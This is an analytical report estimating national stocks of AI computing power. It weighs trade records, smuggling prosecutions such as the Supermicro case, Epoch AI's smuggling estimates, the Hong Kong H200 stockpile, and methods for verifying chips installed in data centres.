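| Megaspeed's agreement with Apex | Delivery due by 28 February 2026 | 44,820 petaflops | $1.1 billion |

At $3.2 million each, the modules must be racks, which hold 72 chips. The order was therefore for 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The imported chips cost about $44,860 each, and there were 98% as many of them. The Apex agreement matches even better, because 44,820 petaflops divided by 249 is exactly 180, the 16-bit speed of one GB300 rack. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

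All three records therefore very probably describe the same machines. Aivres seems to have delivered nearly the whole order to Malaysia, and Megaspeed seems to have bought it to rent to Alibaba's subsidiary. If so, and if the racks have not been moved since, they are in Malaysia, owned by a Singaporean company and used by a Chinese group.

The match also shows why the $13.3 billion total is a poor measure of the amount of hardware. The total counts the same 249 racks twice, as a purchase for $804 million and as a rental for $1.1 billion, and includes another $136 million for related components. It probably also double-counts 2,248 H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres for $547 million, since a separate $445 million agreement with Apex also involves 2,248 modules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, notes that the total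 includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and that the documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, which made its purchases look suspicious. In March 2025 it recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per machine, roughly the price of a 72-GPU rack. If Apex paid the deposits, Alibaba may in effect have financed the hardware, and there would be less need for smuggling to explain where the money came from.

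### Aivres and the $5.6 billion of exports

The New York Times examined the same trade from the supplier's side, reviewing thousands of shipping records, contracts and corporate documents. It found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, according to Asia Times. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023, but is not itself blacklisted.

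Accounts of this investigation give different impressions of whether the servers moved to China, which matters for estimates of national stocks. Asia Times reports that they "ultimately served" Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba, which could mean that those companies rented them. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* describes the exports as "diverted" after reaching Southeast Asia, which suggests that the machines moved. Renting seems more likely for much of the hardware. Crawford, citing CBS, reports that some of the servers went to Megaspeed and to Aolani, a Malaysian company, both of which provide cloud services to Chinese firms. An analyst who read "diverted" literally could count billions of dollars of computing power in China's stock instead of Malaysia's without evidence that the hardware had crossed a border.

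A smaller sale raises the same problem. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes 32 GB200 racks that Aivres sold to an Indonesian company and that ended up "in the hands of" a Chinese AI firm. At 72 chips per rack, that makes 2,304 chips. The Chinese firm could use the racks in Indonesia or take them to China, and a record of the sale to the Indonesian buyer would look the same in either case.

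The Aivres and Megaspeed totals also overlap. The largest Aivres orders in Megaspeed's documents, including the components, come to about $2.5 billion. If Aivres delivered them all, they make up nearly half of its $5.6 billion in exports to the region and more than half of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

### Routes and totals

C4ADS's 50 shipments are tiny compared with the trade they passed through. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* puts Taiwan's exports of GPUs to Malaysia at $3.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, or about $40 million a day. The 50 shipments, collected over three years and three countries, equal about eight hours of that trade, and INPACT's six equal less than half an hour. Some of the exported equipment was probably ordinary computers, but the gap is still large.

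The recorded shipments are also tiny compared with estimates of smuggling. Their total value of $13.4 million would buy about 470 chips at H100 prices, less than 0.2% of the low end of Epoch AI's range for China. An analyst cannot scale up the 470 to get a national total, because nobody knows what fraction of smuggled shipments have truthful descriptions and pass through countries with open records. If next year's search found 500 shipments, the increase could mean that smuggling had grown tenfold or that another country had released its records.

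A single customs entry can be enough to prove a route. If Vietnamese customs recorded a declared shipment of 16 A100s to Hong Kong, investigators have two company names and a date to start from.

Megaspeed's import total is much more useful than the C4ADS total because the company had no reason to hide its imports, and the entries were detailed enough for Bloomberg to count the chips. If half the 136,000 chips were Blackwells and the rest H100s or H200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100e, or just over 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. For large importers, shipment records can give a reasonable total for the chips that entered the country, but not for those that left.

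If all 50,000 missing chips had gone to China, they would have added about 0.6 percentage points to its share of the world total, but Malaysia would have lost almost half of the computing power Megaspeed had imported.

Governments could do more with these records than outside researchers can, because they hold every entry and not just those that data firms can obtain. Malaysian officials could search their import declarations for chip models and count arrivals nationwide. If they also required serial numbers on import and export declarations, they could match a departing server with its arrival, as Gigabyte did with the machine in Shanghai. A smuggler could still leave the number off a box of "components", but the server would remain listed under the importer's name, and inspectors could ask to see it.

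## Smuggling: prosecuted cases and estimates of what goes undetected

Criminal investigators can obtain invoices, messages and bank records, so court files often contain what customs entries leave out, such as who really ordered a server and where it went. But court files cover only schemes that somebody noticed. To estimate how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China, analysts add up the known cases and guess how many more chips went unnoticed, and this guess affects the estimate more than any single case does.

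### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The company, which the indictment calls Company-1, allegedly claimed to be the end user but sent servers on to China.

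EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the group used false documents and non-working replicas to deceive inspectors, so that count may have included few real servers. A treaty that relied on inspectors to count chips would also need them to test the machines.

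It is easy to read the $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, but it is the amount that Company-1 bought. The indictment makes two narrower claims about what reached China:

| Allegation | Value | Approximate computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 bought servers in 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 141,000 H100e |
| Most of the servers it ordered went to China | over $1.25 billion | over 70,000 H100e |
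| Servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 | at least $510 million | 29,000 H100e |

The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion of the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. That implies an average of about $31,000 per chip, which may be a little low. Megaspeed's orders from another server maker came to about $30,400 per H200 and $44,900 per GB300. If half the chips were bought at each price, $2.5 billion would buy about 66,000 chips, or 116,000 H100e.

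#### Allegation, plea and proof

All three amounts are still allegations. On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not by itself establish the $2.5 billion or the $510 million, because none of the four offences requires proof of a particular quantity.

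Liaw's trial may produce better figures, because Sun agreed in his plea deal to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. EconoTimes gives his court date as 3 May 2027, so the court may have postponed the trial again. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

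Supermicro is not a defendant, and in August it said a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It has also disclosed subpoenas and inquiries from prosecutors, the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*), so more of its sales records may become public.

A jury will have to decide whether Liaw knowingly took part. If it acquitted him because it doubted that he knew, the servers could still be in China. Courts also exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, and a judge has already excluded key evidence in one of five American prosecutions over Nvidia hardware that EconoTimes reviewed. Counting only the chips that prosecutors had proved in court to be in China would therefore give far too few. Weighting each allegation by how likely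 it is that the chips arrived makes more sense for a stock estimate.

### What the known cases add up to

Epoch AI has listed twelve cases of alleged or suspected diversion from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so the other ten cases total about 30,000.

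Nearly nine-tenths of the total therefore depends on two cases, and the evidence for one of them, Megaspeed, is much weaker than for the other. It comes from press reports of chips missing from an inspection, which Nvidia later said it had found. Without Megaspeed, the total falls to about 171,000 H100e. Epoch cites stronger evidence, a plea deal, that 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global reached China, but these make up less than 1% of the total.

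Prosecutors have brought more cases since Epoch published its list in April 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Supermicro employees, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls it the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. According to EconoTimes, the prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would hold about 600 chips, or 1,400 H100e.

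The Taiwanese case is far smaller, but its figures are unusually useful because they separate the servers in the scheme from the 57% that arrived. Epoch assumes that between 50% and 100% of the Supermicro servers reached China. The Taiwanese figure is near the bottom of that range, but one case is too little evidence to change the assumption.

The Californian case described earlier is larger. The accused allegedly smuggled $300 million in servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that he owns a technology company. At the same price per H100e as the Supermicro servers, $300 million is about 17,000 H100e, which would raise the known total by 6%.

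### From known cases to a total

Epoch's estimate has two halves. The first, which it calls the diversion side, starts from the known cases and works in four steps:

1. **Allegations.** It begins with the 282,000 H100e, which excludes attempts known to have failed.
2. **Arrival.** It allows for chips that never reached China. In the model, between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrive, as do anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
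3. **Accuracy.** It reduces the result because some reports are wrong. The middle assumption is that 80% of what they allege is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%.
4. **Detection.** It divides by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that appear in known cases. The middle assumption is about 25%.

Epoch runs these steps through the same kind of simulation as its sales estimates, but a rough version needs only middle values. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest come to about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves about 150,000. The last step is then:

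**total smuggled = 150,000 ÷ detection rate**

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Not yet detected (H100e) | Total as share of world computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 | 7.5% |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 | 3% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 0.9% |

So the same cases can support totals that differ eightfold. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e for this side, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the rough version is fairly close to that.

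Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated total, which would be 250,000 at a rate of 60%.

#### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch bases its middle estimate partly on studies of other offences, which put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can go back through the company's books and find earlier shipments. This happened in the Supermicro case, where a single indictment covered two years of sales.

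Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out how much evasion they normally miss. No government inspects a random sample of AI chip buyers, so undetected chip smuggling cannot be estimated this way.

Another way to judge the detection rate is to work out how much undiscovered smuggling it implies. In the rough calculation, about 106,000 H100e from the Supermicro scheme reached China. At a 25% detection rate, the undetected chips would equal about four more schemes of that size, and at 10% about thirteen, or some $24 billion of servers. It is hard to believe that thirteen schemes that large went undiscovered, though many small deals could account for some of the chips.

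The Supermicro case suggests that even a very large smuggling scheme can continue for a long time. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a 2026 account of the indictment, describes how Supermicro's compliance team put shipments to Company-1 on hold and started audits, but sales continued. Gerut reports that a separate company investigation in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although court records suggest the alleged scheme was under way at the time.

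The detection rate for any given year should also rise as investigators uncover more of that year's smuggling. If the Californian man's alleged shipments took place before 2026, they were among the undetected chips in Epoch's April estimate. After his arrest, they would count as detected, but adding 17,000 H100e to the estimated total of 660,000 would be a mistake because that total already allows for cases like his.

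The share of chip smuggling that is detected could be estimated in the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. For chips, the known diversion cases could serve as the first catch and chips on sale in China as the second. The Financial Times found that dealers had sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, and the $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China within the same months. The detection rate for that period would be around 50% if all of those servers were included in the newspaper's total, but it could be far lower if none were.

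Epoch AI could not determine how much the two groups overlap. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro products repeatedly but also found Dell and Asus machines, and some of the Supermicro machines could have come from other smugglers. Serial numbers from servers on sale would show the overlap. Even with that information, the method would probably overstate the detection rate, because big schemes are more likely than small ones to attract both prosecutors and reporters.

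### Counting sellers in China

The second half of Epoch's estimate, the resale side, starts from the market inside China. Selling these chips is not illegal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month and spoke to 11. Epoch's calculation is essentially:

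**chips smuggled = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through vendors**

The estimate for 2024 assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors each sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that vendors handle 57% to 96% of smuggled chips, with a middle value of 82%, because some companies arrange their own smuggling. About 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 to include chips smuggled without a vendor gives a total of about 146,000.

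The number of chips per vendor is the weakest input, because the top of its range is almost sixty times the bottom. It rests on little reporting. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A few large dealers could easily account for most of the market, and reporters who reached 11 or 25 sellers may have missed them.

Multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor can also count the same chips twice. If one broker sells 500 chips to another, who sells them to a data centre, both will honestly report selling 500. Some shops may be advertising chips they do not have, which would also make the estimate too high. Missing dealers who avoid publicity would make it too low.

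Epoch widens the range for 2025 to 20 to 200 vendors because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the new US licence requirement had cut off the H20 and Chinese buyers were looking for alternatives. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Over both years, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

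### Blending the two sides

Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so estimates of chips diverted and chips received should be about the same. Epoch takes a weighted average of the simulation's results for the two, giving more weight to diversion because the cases of diversion have specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

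That median is surprisingly high, given that the two sides' own medians are 530,000 and 700,000 and a weighted average of these that favoured the first would be below 615,000. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. For example, if each side were independently and equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million, each side's median would be 600,000, but the median of their average would be 900,000, because one very high result is enough to pull an average up. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect.

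Averaging also narrows the range. The bottom of the blended range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either side's range because both sides rarely give very low results in the same run. This narrowing assumes that their errors are unrelated, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both sides depend on some of the same newspaper investigations. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range, especially at the bottom.

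Epoch considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, but its model supports less confidence. The model's 90% range starts at 290,000, which leaves about a 5% chance of a lower total, and the diversion side alone gives an even higher chance of a total below 300,000.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates gave lower but similar results. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the amount smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk then based an estimate for 2025 on their figure. The table follows Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets. The totals differ slightly from the sums of the two years because medians of skewed distributions do not add up.

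| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| **Chips, total** | **378,000** (191,000–1,012,000) | **466,000** (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
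| **H100e, total** | **452,000** (194,000–1.3 million) | **663,000** (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch's total is 23% higher by number of chips but 47% higher by computing power, so about half of the disagreement over computing power is about which models people smuggled. For 2024, Epoch assumes about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, which includes a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes about half were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model on the Chinese market that summer, which supports Epoch's assumption.

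ChinaTalk's total also counts each of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. With the CNAS mix of chip models, those chips come to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The three estimates agree fairly well but are far from independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure. The resale side of Epoch's estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and for sales per vendor. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are too high. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria also gave Epoch feedback on its work.

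The Supermicro indictment affects both estimates for 2025. ChinaTalk's median for that year rose 30%, from 240,000 H100e before the charges to 312,000 after them. The indictment described smuggling that had already happened, so an estimate that fully allowed for undetected cases should have risen less. This suggests that ChinaTalk's earlier figure was too low, and that the next large case could raise the new one too.

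Epoch's own diversion-side estimate is the most independent of the three checks, as it uses a list of cases instead of a count of vendors. Its median of 530,000 is fairly close to the resale-side figure of 700,000. But in the rough calculation above, detection rates from 10% to 80% give estimates from 1.5 million down to 190,000, so almost any plausible resale figure would have matched some detection rate. The test would be much harder to pass if the detection rate came from data.

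All three estimates stop at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at Epoch's estimated rate for that year, about 240,000 more H100e would have arrived by mid-2026, for a total of 900,000. That would still be about 3% of the world's computing power, because the world total has grown so quickly. Epoch thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow. The cases prosecutors brought in autumn 2026 are little help in judging whether it did, since charges can come more than a year after the shipments.

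### Comparison with the trade gap

The $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's server records covers the same two years and comes from customs officials, so it is a more independent source. To compare it with the estimates, everything has to be in the same unit. This table uses the Supermicro exchange rate of about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars:

| | Value | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
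| Malaysia–China trade gap | $3.2 billion | 180,000 H100e |
| ChinaTalk's median | $8.0 billion | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI's median | $11.7 billion | 660,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI's 90% range | $5 billion to $28 billion | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The estimate of 180,000 H100e is about twice the 85,000 calculated earlier for the same gap because it assumes that half of the chips are B200s, while the earlier figure assumed that every server contained H100s. Prices are also uncertain, since Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared what they paid a reseller, $3.2 billion would cover only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e.

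If the missing servers all contained smuggled AI chips, this route carried between 13% and 27% of Epoch's median estimate. That share is plausible, but so are the shares implied by other totals, from 5% if the total was 1.6 million H100e to 62% if it was 290,000. The comparison is therefore evidence mainly against very low totals. If only 190,000 H100e had reached China by every route, as an 80% detection rate implies, the servers missing from Malaysia's records would make up between 45% and 95% of all smuggling, which would be surprising given how many cases involve other countries. This argument depends on the missing servers having held smuggled chips, and the different customs rules described earlier could explain part of the gap.

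The indictment places Company-1 in Southeast Asia without naming the country. If the company was in Malaysia, some of its servers could be in both the trade gap and the known cases, so adding the two figures would risk counting those servers twice.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has better records than any other company of where its chips were supposed to go. Until recently it played down the problem, and in December 2025 it called reports of this kind of smuggling "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers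 had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

Huang still denied that Nvidia had broken export rules or knowingly diverted anything. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports that some attempts to inspect shipments had failed, apparently because Megaspeed blocked them. That makes it harder to rely on Nvidia's assurances in late 2025 that it had accounted for Megaspeed's hardware.

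Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that a new compliance chief would report to Huang and the board. The appointment is part of an effort to track exports more closely. Nvidia had earlier planned for the role to report through a committee, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) describes governance concerns about the change.

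Huang's admission is more credible than the earlier denials because Nvidia had a commercial reason for the denials but not for the admission. But all the estimates already allowed for smuggling, and the admission does not help to choose between a detection rate of 10% and one of 80%. Nvidia or a government could narrow that range by checking the serial numbers of servers at 100 randomly chosen buyers in Southeast Asia. The share missing would give a direct estimate of how much hardware had left the region's declared sites, including through schemes that no prosecutor or reporter had found.

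## From delivery to operation: chips in storage, in use and out of service

Even a perfect count of the AI chips in a country would include some that cannot run. A chip may be in a warehouse waiting for the rest of its server, or in a finished rack in a building that has no power or cooling yet. Operators also keep spares, and some chips have broken. The national stock includes all of these, while the installed stock includes only chips that are mounted, powered and able to run. Trade records end at delivery, so analysts estimating the installed stock must also estimate how long installation takes or look for evidence at the data centre.

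### The delay before a chip runs

Installation can take less than three weeks. Nvidia reported in 2024 that the AI company xAI had begun training on its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived. That is close to a best case, because it excludes the time needed to install later racks and because xAI brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. By contrast, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that chips could end up sitting in inventory because the company had too few buildings with power to plug them into. He gave no figure, and two companies are a poor guide to the average delay.

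The average matters because sales have grown so fast. If delivered computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip takes equally long to start running, then:

**installed stock = delivered stock ÷ 2.5^(delay in years)**

| Delay | Share of delivered computing power not yet running |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% |
| 3 months | 20% |
| 6 months | 37% |

A delay that is the same everywhere leaves countries' shares unchanged, but unequal delays can change them a lot. Suppose deliveries grew equally fast everywhere, but American operators needed six months to install chips because grid connections were scarce, while operators elsewhere needed one month. The United States would have 72% of delivered computing power but only about 64% of what was installed. It could then bring a treaty with a 65% threshold into force alone if the treaty counted delivered computing power, but not if it counted installed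 computing power.

Some stored chips have no data centre assigned to them. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a dealer who claimed to have servers there ready to ship to Russia. If the claim is true, those servers count towards Malaysia's national stock for now but may never become part of its installed stock.

### Broken and retired chips

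Meta published unusually detailed failure figures when it described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times and GPU memory faults another 72 times. At that rate, there would be about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Meta presumably scrapped far fewer chips than that, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults.

Even a loss of 9% a year would have a limited effect on estimates of national shares. At recent growth rates, the average unit of computing power is only about 13 months old, so the estimated world total would be roughly 9% too high. China's share would fall slightly if its chips were older than average. If they averaged two years old, its share would fall from 10% to about 9.2%.

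Retirement through age matters even less. Large cloud companies typically depreciate servers over five or six years, but this accounting assumption does not show when they remove the machines. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold more than four years ago make up less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold, so scrapping all of them would barely change the total. Old models make up a larger share by number, so counting chips requires a better estimate of retirements than counting H100-equivalents (H100e).

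A chip that leaves one data centre may be used in another. If an American operator sells its used A100s to a company in Brazil, an analyst who treats them as scrapped will underestimate both Brazil's stock and the world total.

### The Hong Kong stockpile

The clearest example of delivered chips that are not running is in Hong Kong. In November 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let in some of the chips but had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

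The US government had allowed this trade, and the Chinese government was restricting it to avoid depending more on American technology. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) had concluded in February that H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's push to use its own hardware. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials might allow companies to buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, to train models, and wanted them to use Chinese processors to run finished ones. If that limit holds, at least 400,000 of the stored chips have no approved way into the mainland.

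Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, compared with the about $30,000 Megaspeed paid for each of its H200s. Anyone who could get a stored server across the boundary would make a large profit. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already gone through intermediaries and indirect routes.

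Leaks from Hong Kong would look different in trade data from diversion through Malaysia. Importers may have no reason to hide the Malaysian shipments from Chinese customs, but a chip from the Hong Kong stockpile may have an American licence and no Chinese import approval, which would give the importer a reason to hide it. China's import records would then omit the chip, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that it was still in Hong Kong.

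The 600,000 figure comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible. Forkast had put Nvidia's H200 inventory at about 700,000, and 600,000 would be enough to give eight buyers the full allowance of 75,000 each that TrendForce reported. American tariff receipts could provide a check, since the 25% duty on 600,000 chips at $30,000 each should have raised about $4.5 billion. Many of the chips are unlikely to be running unnoticed in Hong Kong, because all 600,000 would need 900 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, which is almost two-thirds of the capacity of all Malaysia's data centres.

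The same 600,000 chips would count differently under each rule that a treaty might adopt:

| Basis of the count | Where the chips count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US licences | China | Officials approved them for Chinese buyers, along with others that never left |
| US export statistics | Hong Kong | American statisticians list it separately from China |
| Customs territory | Hong Kong | It has its own customs service, and mainland customs has not recorded the chips |
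| National territory | China | Hong Kong is part of China |
| Ownership | China, the United States or elsewhere | It depends on whether the buyers, Nvidia or a distributor own them while they are in storage |
| Installation | Nowhere | Nobody has mounted them or switched them on |

If the world's computing power kept growing at its recent rate, it reached about 43 million H100e by the end of October 2026, and the stockpile would be 1.4% of that. If Epoch AI's 10% estimate of China's share excludes these chips, including them would raise it to a little over 11%. The effect on Hong Kong's share is far larger. All countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of the world total, so Hong Kong could rank among the larger holders if chips are counted by customs territory, even without running any of them.

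A treaty based on customs territory would also let Beijing choose when the chips counted, because it could withhold import approval until after the counting date and then admit all 600,000. A rule based on national territory would remove that option.

### Evidence from inside and around data centres

Analysts can check trade records against evidence of machines in place. The main kinds of evidence have different strengths:

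| Evidence | What it can identify | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers read on site | Individual machines, and their models and first buyers if the maker cooperates | Operators can move machines between visits, and inspectors see only declared sites |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, and the most hardware they could run | Analysts must guess the chip model and how full the building is |
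| Public registers of large clusters | Named clusters, often with their owners and chips | Missing sites |
| Financing records | Machines that secure a loan or lease | One machine can appear in several deals |
| Exposed monitoring systems | The models of chips that are switched on | An internet address can give the wrong location |

#### Serial numbers

Inspectors can check a sample of servers instead of every machine. If they choose 100 at random from an operator's list and find all of them, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the servers on the list are missing. The operator must not know in advance which servers the inspectors will choose, or it could bring in machines from another site.

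A sample like this tests whether the entries on a list are true but does not reveal unlisted machines. In a dispute like the one over Megaspeed, where Nvidia's inspectors counted far fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported, serial numbers would show which machines were missing. Officials in other countries could then look for those numbers.

#### Satellite images and power

Satellite images show the size of a site, its electrical equipment and often its cooling units. Analysts use these to estimate how much power the site can supply to its machines, then divide by the power each chip needs. The result depends heavily on the chip model. A site with 100 megawatts could run about 67,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. It could run 50,000 B200s at roughly 2 kilowatts each, equal to 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If it used Huawei's Ascend 910C, at perhaps 1.8 kilowatts each, it would have only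 about 43,000 H100e.

A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run, however many it has received. Meter readings are better evidence, because a half-empty building uses much less electricity than a full one, but few operators publish them.

This kind of observation is particularly useful for Chinese-made chips, because they do not appear in customs data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest.

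Estimating a whole stock from a few sites is riskier. Epoch's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, scaled up from two sites, was almost 80% too high. If the figure for those two sites was right, nearly all of the error came from the guess about chips elsewhere.

#### Public registers of large clusters

Registers of large clusters have a similar weakness, because their compilers rely on announcements, news reports and images of sites that somebody has noticed. The registers described earlier leave out most of the world's AI chips.

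Low coverage distorts national shares only if it differs between countries, as it probably does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives China 15% of recorded computing power, while the customs-based estimate is 10%. If 10% were the true share, the register would have to include Chinese machines about 1.6 times as completely as other countries' machines, which seems unlikely because Chinese operators disclose so little. China's share may have been higher in March 2025, the date of the register's figures, or the customs-based estimate may be too low.

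#### Chinese financing records

Companies that borrow against their servers have to describe them to the lender. China's central bank runs a credit registry that includes these descriptions, and Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) uses it to identify up to 764 servers and computing modules listed by companies linked to Megaspeed's founder. Five leasing deals in 2024 covered up to 512 servers, and another company pledged 252 modules in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. Four of the leases list the equipment at a data centre in Shanghai, but the documents for the later loan give no location.

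The count of 764 may include some machines twice. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) notes that the values cover property under financing arrangements and do not necessarily represent separate purchases. One deal involved 128 servers at up to $450,000 each, or at most $57.6 million in total, and another involved 128 servers worth $57 million. These could be two separate orders or one batch that the owner financed twice.

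The records that Reuters reviewed do not establish that the servers contained banned chips or how they reached China, but one entry gives a clue to the chip model. It lists 1,024 processors with a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". An H100 or H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the borrower may have copied the speed of one chip and used the wrong unit. If the figure is instead the total for all the processors, each performs about 966 trillion, which is close to that speed and more than six times the speed of an H20. But the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, has the same 16-bit speed as the H100 and H200, so the entry is not proof of smuggling.

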